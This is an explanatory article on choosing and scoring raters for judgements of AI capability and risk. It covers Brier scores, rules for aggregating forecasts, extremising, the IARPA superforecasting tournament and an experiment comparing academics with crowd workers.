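# Choosing raters for judgements of AI capability and risk: lay people, crowds, specialists and forecasters compared

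## Who the raters are and how their estimates are scored

Elicitation is a set procedure for getting numerical judgements from people, usually about quantities that nobody can measure directly. Fields such as nuclear safety have long used it. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) use it to estimate what future systems will be able to do, how likely people are to misuse them, and how much harm would follow. Anyone who gives such an estimate is a rater, whatever their expertise. Raters with different backgrounds often disagree, so anyone who relies on the estimates needs to know who gave them and whether they can be checked.

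### Why measurement is not enough

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe risk against past events, as insurers can check a flood model against flood records, because no AI catastrophe has happened and records of near misses are poor. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare AI models, fill only part of the gap. A high score on a hacking benchmark is evidence that an AI model has a skill, but the risk also depends on who wants to attack, which targets they choose, how well those targets defend themselves, and how both sides adapt. Incident records are also limited, because databases of software vulnerabilities typically omit any contribution from AI, and once attackers use AI routinely there will be no AI-free baseline for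 comparison.

Regulators have nonetheless begun to expect numerical estimates of risk. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risk by "state of the art" methods, without defining them. Jackson and colleagues regard the growing use of expert judgement as partly a way to make up for weak evaluations. They also note that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from, so elicitation can extend measurement but is a poor replacement for it.

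### The rater pools

A rater pool is the group from which a study draws its raters. The broadest pool is the lay public, meaning adults with no special knowledge of the subject. Careful studies sample or reweight them to match a country's population. Crowd workers earn a fee per task through online marketplaces such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk. Most are also lay people, but they volunteered for this kind of work and may not resemble the general population. Students are convenient for university researchers and range from first-year undergraduates who stand in for the public to doctoral candidates who are nearly specialists.

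Domain experts have professional or research knowledge of the subject of the question, so a person can be an expert on one question and a lay person on another. A virologist, for example, may be an expert on whether a laboratory protocol would work but a lay person on what next year's language models will be able to explain. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe considered domain experts the most valid source of estimates. They also thought that meaningful answers require people who know both the field and AI, and that such people are very scarce.

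Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. They first drew attention in a tournament funded by a United States intelligence research agency. The workshop participants saw them as a possible partial substitute for specialists. It remained an open question whether they can usefully estimate, for example, how much a given model would help with one step of a cyberattack.

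Anyone may register and forecast on the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, so their users select themselves, and they also choose which questions to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models, with human direction and fact-checking, credits such platforms with reacting quickly to news and with a good record on well-specified, short-term questions. It also warns that technologists of a particular outlook may be over-represented, that some participants have money in AI companies, and that wealthy traders can move a thin market on a distant question.

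Some projects ask several groups of raters the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. Researchers have also begun to ask language models in place of people. Language models are cheap and always available, but using them to estimate the danger from language models is circular.

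### Four kinds of question

A comparison of raters means little unless the reader knows what kind of question they answered, because that determines whether anyone can find out who was right.

Some questions are about events that will be settled within a few years, so anyone can score the forecasts against the outcomes while the forecasts still matter. In one round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, participants forecast technology companies' valuations and hiring and the construction of very large computing facilities, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

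Forecasts of rare or distant events are harder to score. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%. That forecast can be scored only if humanity survives, and survival would barely distinguish a forecast of 3% from one of 0.03%. The usual workaround is to judge raters by their record on short-term questions and assume that their skill carries over. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this assumption is safe. Nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level, and accuracy on elections or commodity prices may not transfer to an unprecedented event.

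Conditional questions take the form "if a model can do X, what is the yearly risk of Y?" They suit decisions better than plain forecasts do. As Sarma and colleagues point out, an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that chance. Analysts also use conditional questions when they break a risk into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure for estimating uplift, meaning how much access to an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a task, or the harm that follows. The risk models often contain tens of parameters, such as the number of attackers or the success rate of one step in an attack. For each parameter, experts give a best guess and a range at five levels of AI capability, each represented by a benchmark task. They follow the IDEA protocol, a version of the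 Delphi method in which raters estimate, see the group's answers and estimate again.

Conditional estimates are hard to score. They can't be scored if no model ever reaches the stated capability, and even if one does, somebody still has to observe how often the harm follows. Errors also compound when analysts multiply estimates together, so three estimates that are each double the true value produce a risk estimate eight times the true value.

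Ratings of severity or priority can't be scored against outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with "catastrophic" meaning, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. No later event could show that a mean rating of 3.5 should have been 3. The scale also mixes deaths, money and intangible harms such as damage to democracy, so two experts who give the same rating may have different harms in mind. The study also reports probabilities of catastrophe over five years. Saeri and colleagues describe these as summaries of expert belief, although they look like ordinary forecasts, and add that small changes to the wording of the scale could move a risk across their 10% reference line.

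### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 representing how likely an event is. The most common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better. A rater who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A rater who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a rater who knows nothing about the questions.

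Raters do best on this score by stating what they believe. If an event has a true probability p and the rater states f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term reflects the event's uncertainty, which the rater can't control. The second is zero only when f equals p. For an event with a true probability of 70%, an estimate of 70% scores 0.21 on average, and an estimate of 100% scores 0.30.

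A good score depends on both calibration and discrimination. A rater is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about three in ten of the events given a 30% chance occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. If 30 of 100 possible events happen, a rater who says 30% every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and scores 0.21. A second rater gives 60% to 40 of the events, of which 24 happen, and 10% to the other 60, of which 6 happen. This rater is just as well calibrated but discriminates better, and scores 0.15. A third rater who sorts the events into the same two groups but gives them 90% and 1% discriminates as well as the second, but overconfidence worsens the score to 0.19. Such overconfidence is easier to fix than poor discrimination, because practice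 or a statistical correction can adjust the probabilities but can't supply knowledge the rater lacks.

The Brier score does little to distinguish good estimates of rare events from bad ones. If an event has a true probability of 1%, a rater who says 0.1%, ten times too low, scores on average only 0.00008 worse than a rater who gets it exactly right. It would take an enormous number of similar questions to tell the two apart. For a rater who says 10%, ten times too high, the average difference is a hundred times as large (0.0081), but still small. On questions about catastrophe, where raters often disagree by factors of ten, a good average Brier score on everyday questions is therefore weak evidence about who is right.

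### Combining several raters

Most studies combine many raters' answers into one reported estimate. This step is called aggregation, and the choice of rule can change the result a great deal. If five raters put the chance of some disaster at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is 15.6%.

The mean is their sum divided by five, 15.6%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The geometric mean of odds is the fifth root of the product of the five odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 1% becomes 1 to 99 and 60% becomes 3 to 2. That root is about 0.071, which converts back to a probability of 6.6%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) lists the same rule as the "log-odds mean", because averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result. The three rules respond very differently when a single rater changes.

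| The five estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 10, 60% | 15.6% | 5% | 6.6% |
| 1, 2, 5, 10, 20% | 7.6% | 5% | 4.7% |
| 0.01, 2, 5, 10, 60% | 15.4% | 5% | 2.7% |

One very high risk estimate largely determines the mean, but the mean barely changes if a rater lowers their estimate a hundredfold. Neither affects the median. The geometric mean of odds responds to extreme estimates at either end, which is an advantage if a rater who says 0.01% has relevant knowledge and a drawback if that rater is careless with small numbers.

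The right rule for combining estimates depends on why the raters differ. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea whom to trust. It defends taking the mean, which gives 5.5%, over the geometric mean of odds, which gives 3.2%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, support averaging in that situation, because it is correct when one of several cases applies and we don't know which. They show that the geometric rule is exact under other conditions, for instance when both reports repeat the same evidence.

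When raters hold separate evidence, the mean and median of their estimates are both too moderate. If two raters start from even odds and each reaches 80% on independent evidence, their combined estimate should be about 94%, because their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1. A mean or median can't exceed the highest estimate it combines, so here it would stay at 80%.

In practice, the differences between rules are often small. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which worked with sets of thirty forecasts from forecasting tournaments, found that the median generally did better than the mean. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of machine forecasting, compared four rules on the forecasts of three language models and got Brier scores between 0.194 and 0.197, too close to tell apart given margins of error of about 0.02. Neither result is much help with catastrophic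 risk, where estimates can differ by factors of a hundred. The table above better shows how much the choice of rule matters there.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

The best-known success of averaging is Francis Galton's 1907 analysis of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the combined guess was within 1% of the truth. A simple identity lies behind such results:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates.

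If a model scores 80 on a benchmark and three raters guessed 40, 50 and 60, their squared errors are 1,600, 900 and 400, which average 966.7. The guesses have a mean of 50 and a variance of 66.7. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 966.7 − 66.7 = 900, which is the squared error of the mean guess, (80 − 50)². Since a variance is never negative, the mean guess's squared error is never larger than the raters' average squared error. The same holds for Brier scores. If the disaster in the earlier example does not happen, the five raters' scores average 0.075 and their mean forecast scores 0.024.

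More varied raters don't necessarily produce a better average, because variance and the raters' average error move together. Adding a fourth rater who guesses 110 raises the mean to 65 and cuts its squared error from 900 to 225. Adding one who guesses 0 instead also raises the variance, from 67 to 519, but doubles the squared error to 1,806. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this objection to the political use of the identity, with an example in which diversity rises more than threefold and squared error more than fortyfold.

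Data from real forecasters support the objection. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined a long-running survey of professional economists in the United States, with about 37 respondents per forecast of national output on average. When the economists disagreed more, the error of their mean forecast tended to be larger, presumably because hard questions produce both. Across almost 10,000 sets of forecasts for several economic indicators, the mean beat most of the individuals in fewer than 70% of cases and beat all of them in under 2%. That is a real advantage, though smaller than the ox example suggests. It also depends on how error is measured. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014), which models crowds whose members' judgements are correlated, notes that replacing squared error with absolute error can change the conclusions.

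Averaging does not remove errors that the raters share. In the benchmark example, all three guesses were too low, perhaps because all three raters had last year's models in mind. Adding a thousand raters with the same habit would not have helped. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends diverse panels to average out individual biases, which is sound advice to the extent that the raters' biases are individual rather than shared.

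A rough calculation can help compare pools of raters. If every member of a pool shares an error s, and individual errors scatter independently around it with variance v, then the expected squared error of the mean of n raters is s² + v/n. For example, 300 crowd workers with a shared error of 10 points and a standard deviation of 40 points would have an expected squared error of 100 + 1,600/300, or about 105. One specialist with no systematic error and a standard deviation of 15 points would do worse, at 225, but the mean of five such specialists would do better, at 45. If those five also shared an error of 10 points, their expected squared error would rise to 145, which is worse than the crowd's.

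## The IARPA tournament: selecting, training and combining forecasters

Averaging works better when individual raters make smaller errors, and one large experiment tested several ways to reduce those errors. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the United States intelligence agencies, paid university groups to compete at forecasting world events. More than 25,000 people made well over a million predictions, according to Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat four other groups, which IARPA stopped funding after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

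The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned its volunteers to different kinds of training and different ways of working, and offered them all the same questions. Differences in accuracy between these groups are therefore good evidence of how well each method worked.

### The volunteers and their questions

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Their average age was 36, 83% were men, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Even the project's untrained forecasters were therefore very different from the lay public.

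In the first year 1,593 people gave probabilities, and another 653 traded on a prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as the forecast. Those who gave probabilities received one of two kinds of training or none. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams of up to 25. In the second year the project kept only the more effective kind of training, which it compared with no training, and the teams, which it compared with people working alone.

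IARPA chose the questions. Typical questions were whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, or whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Over the two years 199 questions closed, having been open for an average of 102 days. Forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed. They received $150 to $250 a year regardless of their accuracy, and those who did well appeared on a public leader board.

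The tournament used the original Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome and runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question it is twice the version introduced earlier, so a forecast of 50% scores 0.5. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined 743 people who forecast in both years. Their average score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who spread the probability evenly over the possible answers. Because people picked their own questions, the researchers also standardised scores within each question, so that nobody gained by choosing easy ones.

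### An hour of probability training

The training took about 45 minutes at first and never more than an hour. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes its content and follows its effect through all four years. Trainees learned to find a set of similar past cases, called a comparison class, and start from how often the event happened in them. They also learned to average estimates from polls, models and experts, use statistical models where these exist, revise forecasts in proportion to new evidence, and watch for overconfidence and other common biases. Later versions added advice on political reasoning, such as working out who holds power and what they want.

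Chang and colleagues illustrate comparison classes with the American claim in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of the world's countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as did 3 of the 18 countries in the Middle East (17%). These rates are only a starting point. To move from 17% to 95%, an analyst needs evidence that is about 95 times as likely if Iraq has the weapons as if it does not.

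Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones in every year:

| Year | Untrained, mean Brier score | Trained, mean Brier score | Improvement reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These figures cover only people who attempted more than 30 questions in the year. That slightly weakens the random assignment, because training changed how many questions people attempted. But Mellers and colleagues (2014) found the effect among nearly all participants in the first two years, so it doesn't depend on this restriction. The first-year figure is for probability training. The alternative, scenario training, taught people to imagine several futures and question their assumptions. It did about as well in Chang and colleagues' sample (11%) and somewhat worse in the larger sample.

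Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones at both the start and the end of each nine-month tournament. It is less clear how long the benefit of one session would last on its own, because returning forecasters stayed in the group they had first joined and the project kept revising the course. Unlike training, having forecast in an earlier year did not significantly improve accuracy, although people who revised their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate.

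It is also unclear which part of the course improved accuracy. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes for the principles they had used in each forecast. Those who cited comparison classes were more accurate, while citing the political advice was not associated with accuracy. But forecasters chose what to tick, and they may have cited comparison classes mostly on questions that had obvious ones.

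Mellers and colleagues found that a short course improved forecasters' calibration and, more clearly, their discrimination, which they call resolution. The gain in discrimination is less expected than a drop in overconfidence, because the course supplied no facts about Greece or North Korea. A likely reason for it is that the advice led people to look for information they would otherwise have ignored, such as historical frequencies and other people's models.

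### Working in teams

Team discussion had a larger effect than training. In the first year people who could see the spread of others' forecasts did better than those who worked entirely alone, and team members did better still. Mellers and colleagues (2014) give second-year scores at three points in the life of a question, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
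|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Compared with untrained people working alone, forecasters in the middle weeks had scores 8% lower if they were only trained, 18% lower if they only worked in teams, and 28% lower if they did both. In the first and last weeks, trained teams did no better than untrained ones. In the 2015 analysis by Mellers and colleagues, the correlation with standardised scores was 0.17 for training and 0.30 for working in teams. Squaring these correlations shows that training accounted for about 3% of the variation between forecasters and teams for about 9%, so most of the variation had other sources.

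The team effect includes more than discussion, because team members were also coached in how to explain forecasts, criticise them constructively and keep up standards of evidence. Members were scored individually and could read what their teammates thought. If weak forecasters copy strong ones, the average individual error falls, but so does the variance of the estimates, and the group's combined forecast may be no better than before. Members who wrote more comments were more accurate (a correlation of about 0.2), which suggests that they did more than copy, though keen members may just do more of everything.

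Discussion doesn't help forecasters when none of them has the information they need. One question in 2011 was whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea before the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as months passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on the question (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31), because the teams had been more confident that nothing would happen.

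### Selecting the top 2%

After the first year, the project put its 60 best performers, five from each of its twelve experimental groups, into five teams of twelve. It described them as the top 2% and called them superforecasters. It chose them only for their accuracy over a season, not for their qualifications, subject knowledge or reputation.

Superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin in the second year, when their scores should have drifted back towards the average if their earlier success had been mostly luck. In the middle weeks of a question they scored 0.19, about a third lower than trained members of ordinary teams (lower scores are better). *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that they maintained their accuracy for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions.

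Selection was not the only thing that set the superforecasters apart, however. They also worked with equally able colleagues, had a flattering title and put in far more effort, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams. The project didn't randomly assign some of its best performers to stay in ordinary teams, so we can't tell how much of their advantage came from selection and how much from what happened afterwards. An organisation that hires superforecasters to fill in a single questionnaire may get less accurate forecasts than they made in the tournament.

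There is separate evidence that skill persists. Mellers and colleagues (2015) left the elite teams out of their main analysis and ranked the remaining forecasters after 25 questions had closed, when each had attempted about 15. The 100 best and 100 worst in that ranking remained more than half a standard deviation apart over the other 174 questions.

Superforecasters also made finer distinctions than most rating scales allow. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that their accuracy fell significantly when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points. A survey that offers good forecasters only a few verbal categories, such as "unlikely" and "very likely", therefore loses some of the information in their judgements.

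### Extremising

The project also had to turn many forecasts into one. Averages are too moderate when raters hold separate evidence, and extremising corrects for this by pushing the average outwards:

extremised probability = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

Here p is the average forecast and a is a number the analyst estimates from questions with known answers. If a is 1, the forecast stays the same. If a is above 1, the forecast moves towards 0 or 1, and if a is below 1, it moves towards 0.5. With p = 0.70 and a = 2.5, the formula gives 0.410 / (0.410 + 0.049), or about 0.89.

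The formula is easier to understand in odds, which it raises to the power a. Odds of 7 to 3 are about 2.33, and 2.33 to the power 2.5 is about 8.3, which is again a probability of 0.89. In the earlier example of two raters who start from even odds and each reach 80% on independent evidence, the right answer was 16 to 1. This is the square of each rater's odds of 4 to 1, so a = 2 is exactly right for them. If both had read the same article and had no other evidence, a = 1 would be right. The best exponent depends on how much evidence the raters share, so people who have already pooled what they know in a team should need less extremising than strangers.

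The Good Judgment Project extremised its combined forecasts by raising a geometric average of the odds to a power. It also gave less weight to old forecasts and more to those from people who had a good record or put in a lot of effort. Mellers and colleagues (2019) say that the method beat a simple mean of forecasts from a control group by as much as 60%. That figure is for the whole method, so we can't tell from it how much extremising contributed.

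Extremising makes forecasts worse when the average was not too cautious. Moving from 70% to 89% improves the expected Brier score only if events that the group puts at 70% happen more than about 80% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. If they happen 70% of the time, the change worsens the expected score from 0.21 to about 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1.

For rare events, the correction can move the forecast in the wrong direction, because the formula treats 50% as the neutral starting point. Suppose that a type of accident has a 1% chance in a normal year, and two analysts with separate pieces of worrying evidence each arrive at 5%. Each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds by about 5.2, so together they should multiply them by about 27, which gives a probability of about 22%. Extremising 5% with a = 2 instead gives 0.3%, which is below the base rate even though both analysts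 had evidence of higher risk. Measuring the movement from the 1% base rate rather than from 50% would avoid this error, but many questions about AI have no agreed base rate, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a.

### Did superforecasters beat specialists?

The tournament's data provide little evidence on whether superforecasters are more accurate than experts, although people often cite the tournament as proof that they are. The data also do not support the common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%.

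Arb Research's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by a small research consultancy, traces the 30% figure to a study by Goldstein and colleagues. That study compared a prediction market for intelligence analysts with several ways of combining forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The project's best method won, but it drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as a few dozen superforecasters, weighted people by their past accuracy, and extremised the result. The researchers also chose it as the best after seeing the scores, although several similar methods came within 2% of it. The analysts' forecasts came only from market prices, and the market seems to have been thinly traded.

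The advantage disappeared when the two sides used more similar methods. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of the project's forecasts was notably worse. Much of the 30% result therefore seems to come from aggregation, though this comparison can't separate the effect of aggregation from that of the forecasters' skill.

The claim was so widespread that the review at first repeated part of it, saying that superforecasters had outperformed the analysts. A reader objected that the study had no group of only superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work, confirmed this, and the reviewers corrected the text. Good Judgment has since said that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

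The analysts may also not have been a good sample of domain experts. Another reader of the review pointed out that analysts specialise narrowly but could trade on any question, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Some may have treated the market as a break from work. These possibilities are hard to check because much of the information about the market remains secret.

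Outside the tournament, the Arb review found few direct comparisons of forecasters with experts. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only an unpublished extension of that work compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. In other studies, the experts had aims besides accuracy, or there were too few of them to form a good average. The reviewers were almost certain that skilled forecasters beat the general public and fairly sure that they beat simple statistical models, but were less confident that they beat experts. They gave a 40% probability that specialist knowledge helps more in complex fields such as machine learning.

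Tetlock's earlier research, which followed political professionals from the 1980s onwards, found that experts struggled to beat simple statistical rules. This is a good reason not to assume experts are accurate, but the research did not compare them with a group of proven forecasters.

### Finding good forecasters without a tournament

Most research on crowds since Galton's study of guesses at an ox's weight has taken the skill of individual raters as given, as Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) observe in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*. Few organisations can run a year-long tournament to find out whom to ask. The obvious shortcut is to test people's reasoning instead of waiting for their forecasts to resolve.

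The Good Judgment Project's entry tests predicted accuracy only moderately well. In the 2015 analysis by Mellers and colleagues, scores on a test of spotting visual patterns had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy, explaining about 5% of the variation. Tests of political knowledge did about as well, and a questionnaire on open-mindedness did worse, at 0.10. One reason is that the volunteers were so alike. On a three-question test of resisting the obvious wrong answer, they scored nearly as high as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and over 85% of them got each of the arithmetic items right. The pattern test's correlation with accuracy also fell from 0.22 over the first 50 questions to 0.10 over the last 50, perhaps because practice made up for some differences in ability.

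A newer test seems to predict accuracy much better than the older ones. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a paper from the Forecasting Research Institute led by Mark Himmelstein, presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy on a wide variety of questions, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. If this result is repeated in new samples, an hour of testing could replace much of a tournament. The comparison with the older tests is not quite fair, because the tournament's volunteers had already been screened, and any test looks better in a group whose abilities vary widely.

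Another method scores people before the answers are known. Raters predict what other forecasters will say, and those who come closest to the crowd's combined forecast are presumed skilled. An article on the Forecasting Proficiency Test in the newsletter *Telling the Future* reports that such scores identify good forecasters almost as well as scores based on real outcomes do. The method works because crowd forecasts are usually fairly accurate. If the whole crowd made the same mistake, it would give the highest scores to the people who best predict that mistake, whether or not they share it. That is a serious weakness for questions about unprecedented technology. Panels of specialists sometimes use seed questions instead, whose answers the organisers already know.

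### Clear questions with early answers

All these results come from questions that were mostly about politics and economics. None of the 199 questions in the first two years stayed open for more than 418 days. The questions were also worded precisely. For example, one defined a "significant" outbreak of bird flu in China as at least 20 infections and five casualties. Many questions about AI risk can't yet be worded so precisely.

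Some of the forecasters' accuracy came from following the news. Superforecasters' average error score fell from 0.25 in the first week of a question to 0.07 in the last, when much of the uncertainty had gone. Their scores were 46% better than those of untrained people working alone in the first week, and 73% better in the last. A survey that asks for one estimate of an event decades away can draw only on the skill that superforecasters showed in the first week, and they showed it on events only a few months away. Superforecasters have since answered questions about AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

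The training may also be less useful on such questions. Looking for comparison classes was the part most closely linked to accuracy, and the arrival of a new kind of AI system has few obvious ones. One forecaster may compare it with earlier software and another with the industrial revolution, and they will start from very different base rates.

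## Predicting the results of experiments: academics, students and crowd workers

The IARPA tournament could not show whether superforecasters beat specialists, because the two groups never forecast under the same conditions. Experiments allow a fairer comparison, since researchers can ask every pool of raters to predict the same results and score all the answers by the same rule as soon as the experiment ends. The raters must also predict how much an intervention changes what people do, which is close to estimating uplift.

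### A key-pressing task with 15 unknown results

The economists DellaVigna and Pope (2018) used this design in *Predicting Experimental Results* to compare academics with students and crowd workers. In May 2015 they paid people on Mechanical Turk $1 to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, with a point for each pair. Each of the 9,861 participants saw one of 18 versions of the instructions, called treatments, which differed in essentially one paragraph. Some treatments offered a bonus, such as 4 cents per 100 points or 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points. Others promised money to the Red Cross, mentioned how well earlier participants had done, or simply asked people to try as hard as they could. About 550 people took part in each treatment, enough to measure its average score precisely.

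The forecasters saw the average scores from three treatments: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with 10 cents per 100 points. They predicted the average scores in the other 15 treatments using sliders that ran from 1,000 to 2,500. Of the 314 economists and psychologists approached, 208 gave a full set of forecasts. So did 147 doctoral students in economics, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 crowd workers. Forecasters in every group could earn money for accuracy, though the crowd workers' prizes were much smaller.

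The table shows two measures of accuracy. The error is the average distance in points between forecast and result, so lower is better. The rank correlation is 1 if a rater puts all 15 treatments in the right order and about 0 if the order is no better than chance.

| Pool | Error, one rater | Error, average of 20 raters | Error, average of whole pool | Rank correlation, one rater | Rank correlation, average of whole pool |
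|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 169 | 99 | 93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Doctoral students | 168 | 98 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 188 | 94 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 198 | 111 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Crowd workers | 272 | 150 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

### Why averaging helped some pools more than others

Individual academics had much smaller errors than individual crowd workers. The typical crowd worker did worse than someone guessing at random between 1,500 and 2,200 (an error of 224), roughly the range of the three results everyone had seen.

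Averaging mattered more than the choice between academics and students. The academics' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics, and most of the benefit came from the first few raters. Averaging five academics instead of one cut the error from 169 to 114, while averaging all 208 instead of 20 cut it only from 99 to 93. The average did well because it was close on most treatments. Typically, 37% of academics beat it on a given treatment, but they were different people each time.

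Averaging the academics' forecasts didn't help where they made the same mistake. Their worst collective forecast was for a bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points, where they expected 1,657 points and participants scored 1,883. Most of them underestimated how hard people would work for such a small payment.

The crowd workers shared a larger error. The average of 762 workers' predictions was hardly more accurate than the average of 20, so almost all the remaining error was common to the pool. The average of five academics was more accurate than the average of all the crowd workers. A quarter of the workers predicted scores that were at least 200 points too low across the 15 treatments. DellaVigna and Pope suspect that this was because the sliders started towards the left of the scale.

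### Getting the order right

The crowd workers were nonetheless good at ranking the treatments. Individually they did about as well as the academics, and their average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the actual results, the highest of any pool. A rater who sets every forecast 200 points too low makes a large error on each one but still ranks the treatments correctly.

The two measures depend on different abilities. A rater who predicted 1,908 points, the mean of the three known results, for all 15 questions would have had an average error of 129. That is a smaller error than the typical academic's, and the rater would have achieved it without knowing which treatments work best. Much of the apparent accuracy in this task therefore comes from staying close to the known results.

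The finding about order needs some caution because DellaVigna and Pope had not planned to use rank correlation and added it after seminar audiences suggested it. With only 15 treatments, a few changes in rank can also noticeably alter the figure. Crowd size does not explain the result, however, since the correlation still averaged 0.94 in random samples of 208 crowd workers. A cheap crowd might be enough for choosing which of several safeguards to test first, because that may require only the order. Estimating how much harm an AI system could add requires the level, which the crowd got wrong.

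### Seniority, effort and confidence

Senior academics were no more accurate than junior ones. Associate and full professors' errors were 24 and 16 points larger than those of assistant professors, although these differences were no longer statistically significant after controlling for citations and field. Academics with more citations were no more accurate either. Those who had written a paper on the subject of a treatment were no better at predicting its result, and the data rule out an advantage of more than about 9 points.

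Familiarity with the setting did not help either. Academics who had used Mechanical Turk in their research did no better than those who had not. Crowd workers who first did the key-pressing task themselves made errors 24 points larger than those of workers who first did an unrelated task.

Students and crowd workers who finished in under five minutes did worse, but taking longer than that brought no clear gain. Offering crowd workers a larger and more certain reward for accuracy didn't improve their forecasts. Confidence was a somewhat better guide to accuracy than effort. Students and crowd workers who expected more of their forecasts to be close had smaller errors, though their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had the order right.

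A single test question predicted accuracy better than any of these. The task was to predict the result for 4 cents per 100 points, which forecasters could estimate fairly well from the known results for 1 cent and 10 cents. Crowd workers who came 100 points closer on that question were also about 31 points closer on each of the others. The figure was 24 points for students and 10 for academics. DellaVigna and Pope combined this measure with effort, confidence and education to select the most promising fifth of the crowd workers. Groups of 20 from that fifth had an average error of 81 points, compared with 101 for groups of 20 academics. To avoid inflated results, they always predicted a person's accuracy from data on other people.

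The test question served the same purpose as a seed question, and it worked here partly because it closely resembled the other questions. An organiser who wants to screen raters on AI risk would need seed questions that call for the same kind of judgement as the main questions, and those are harder to find.

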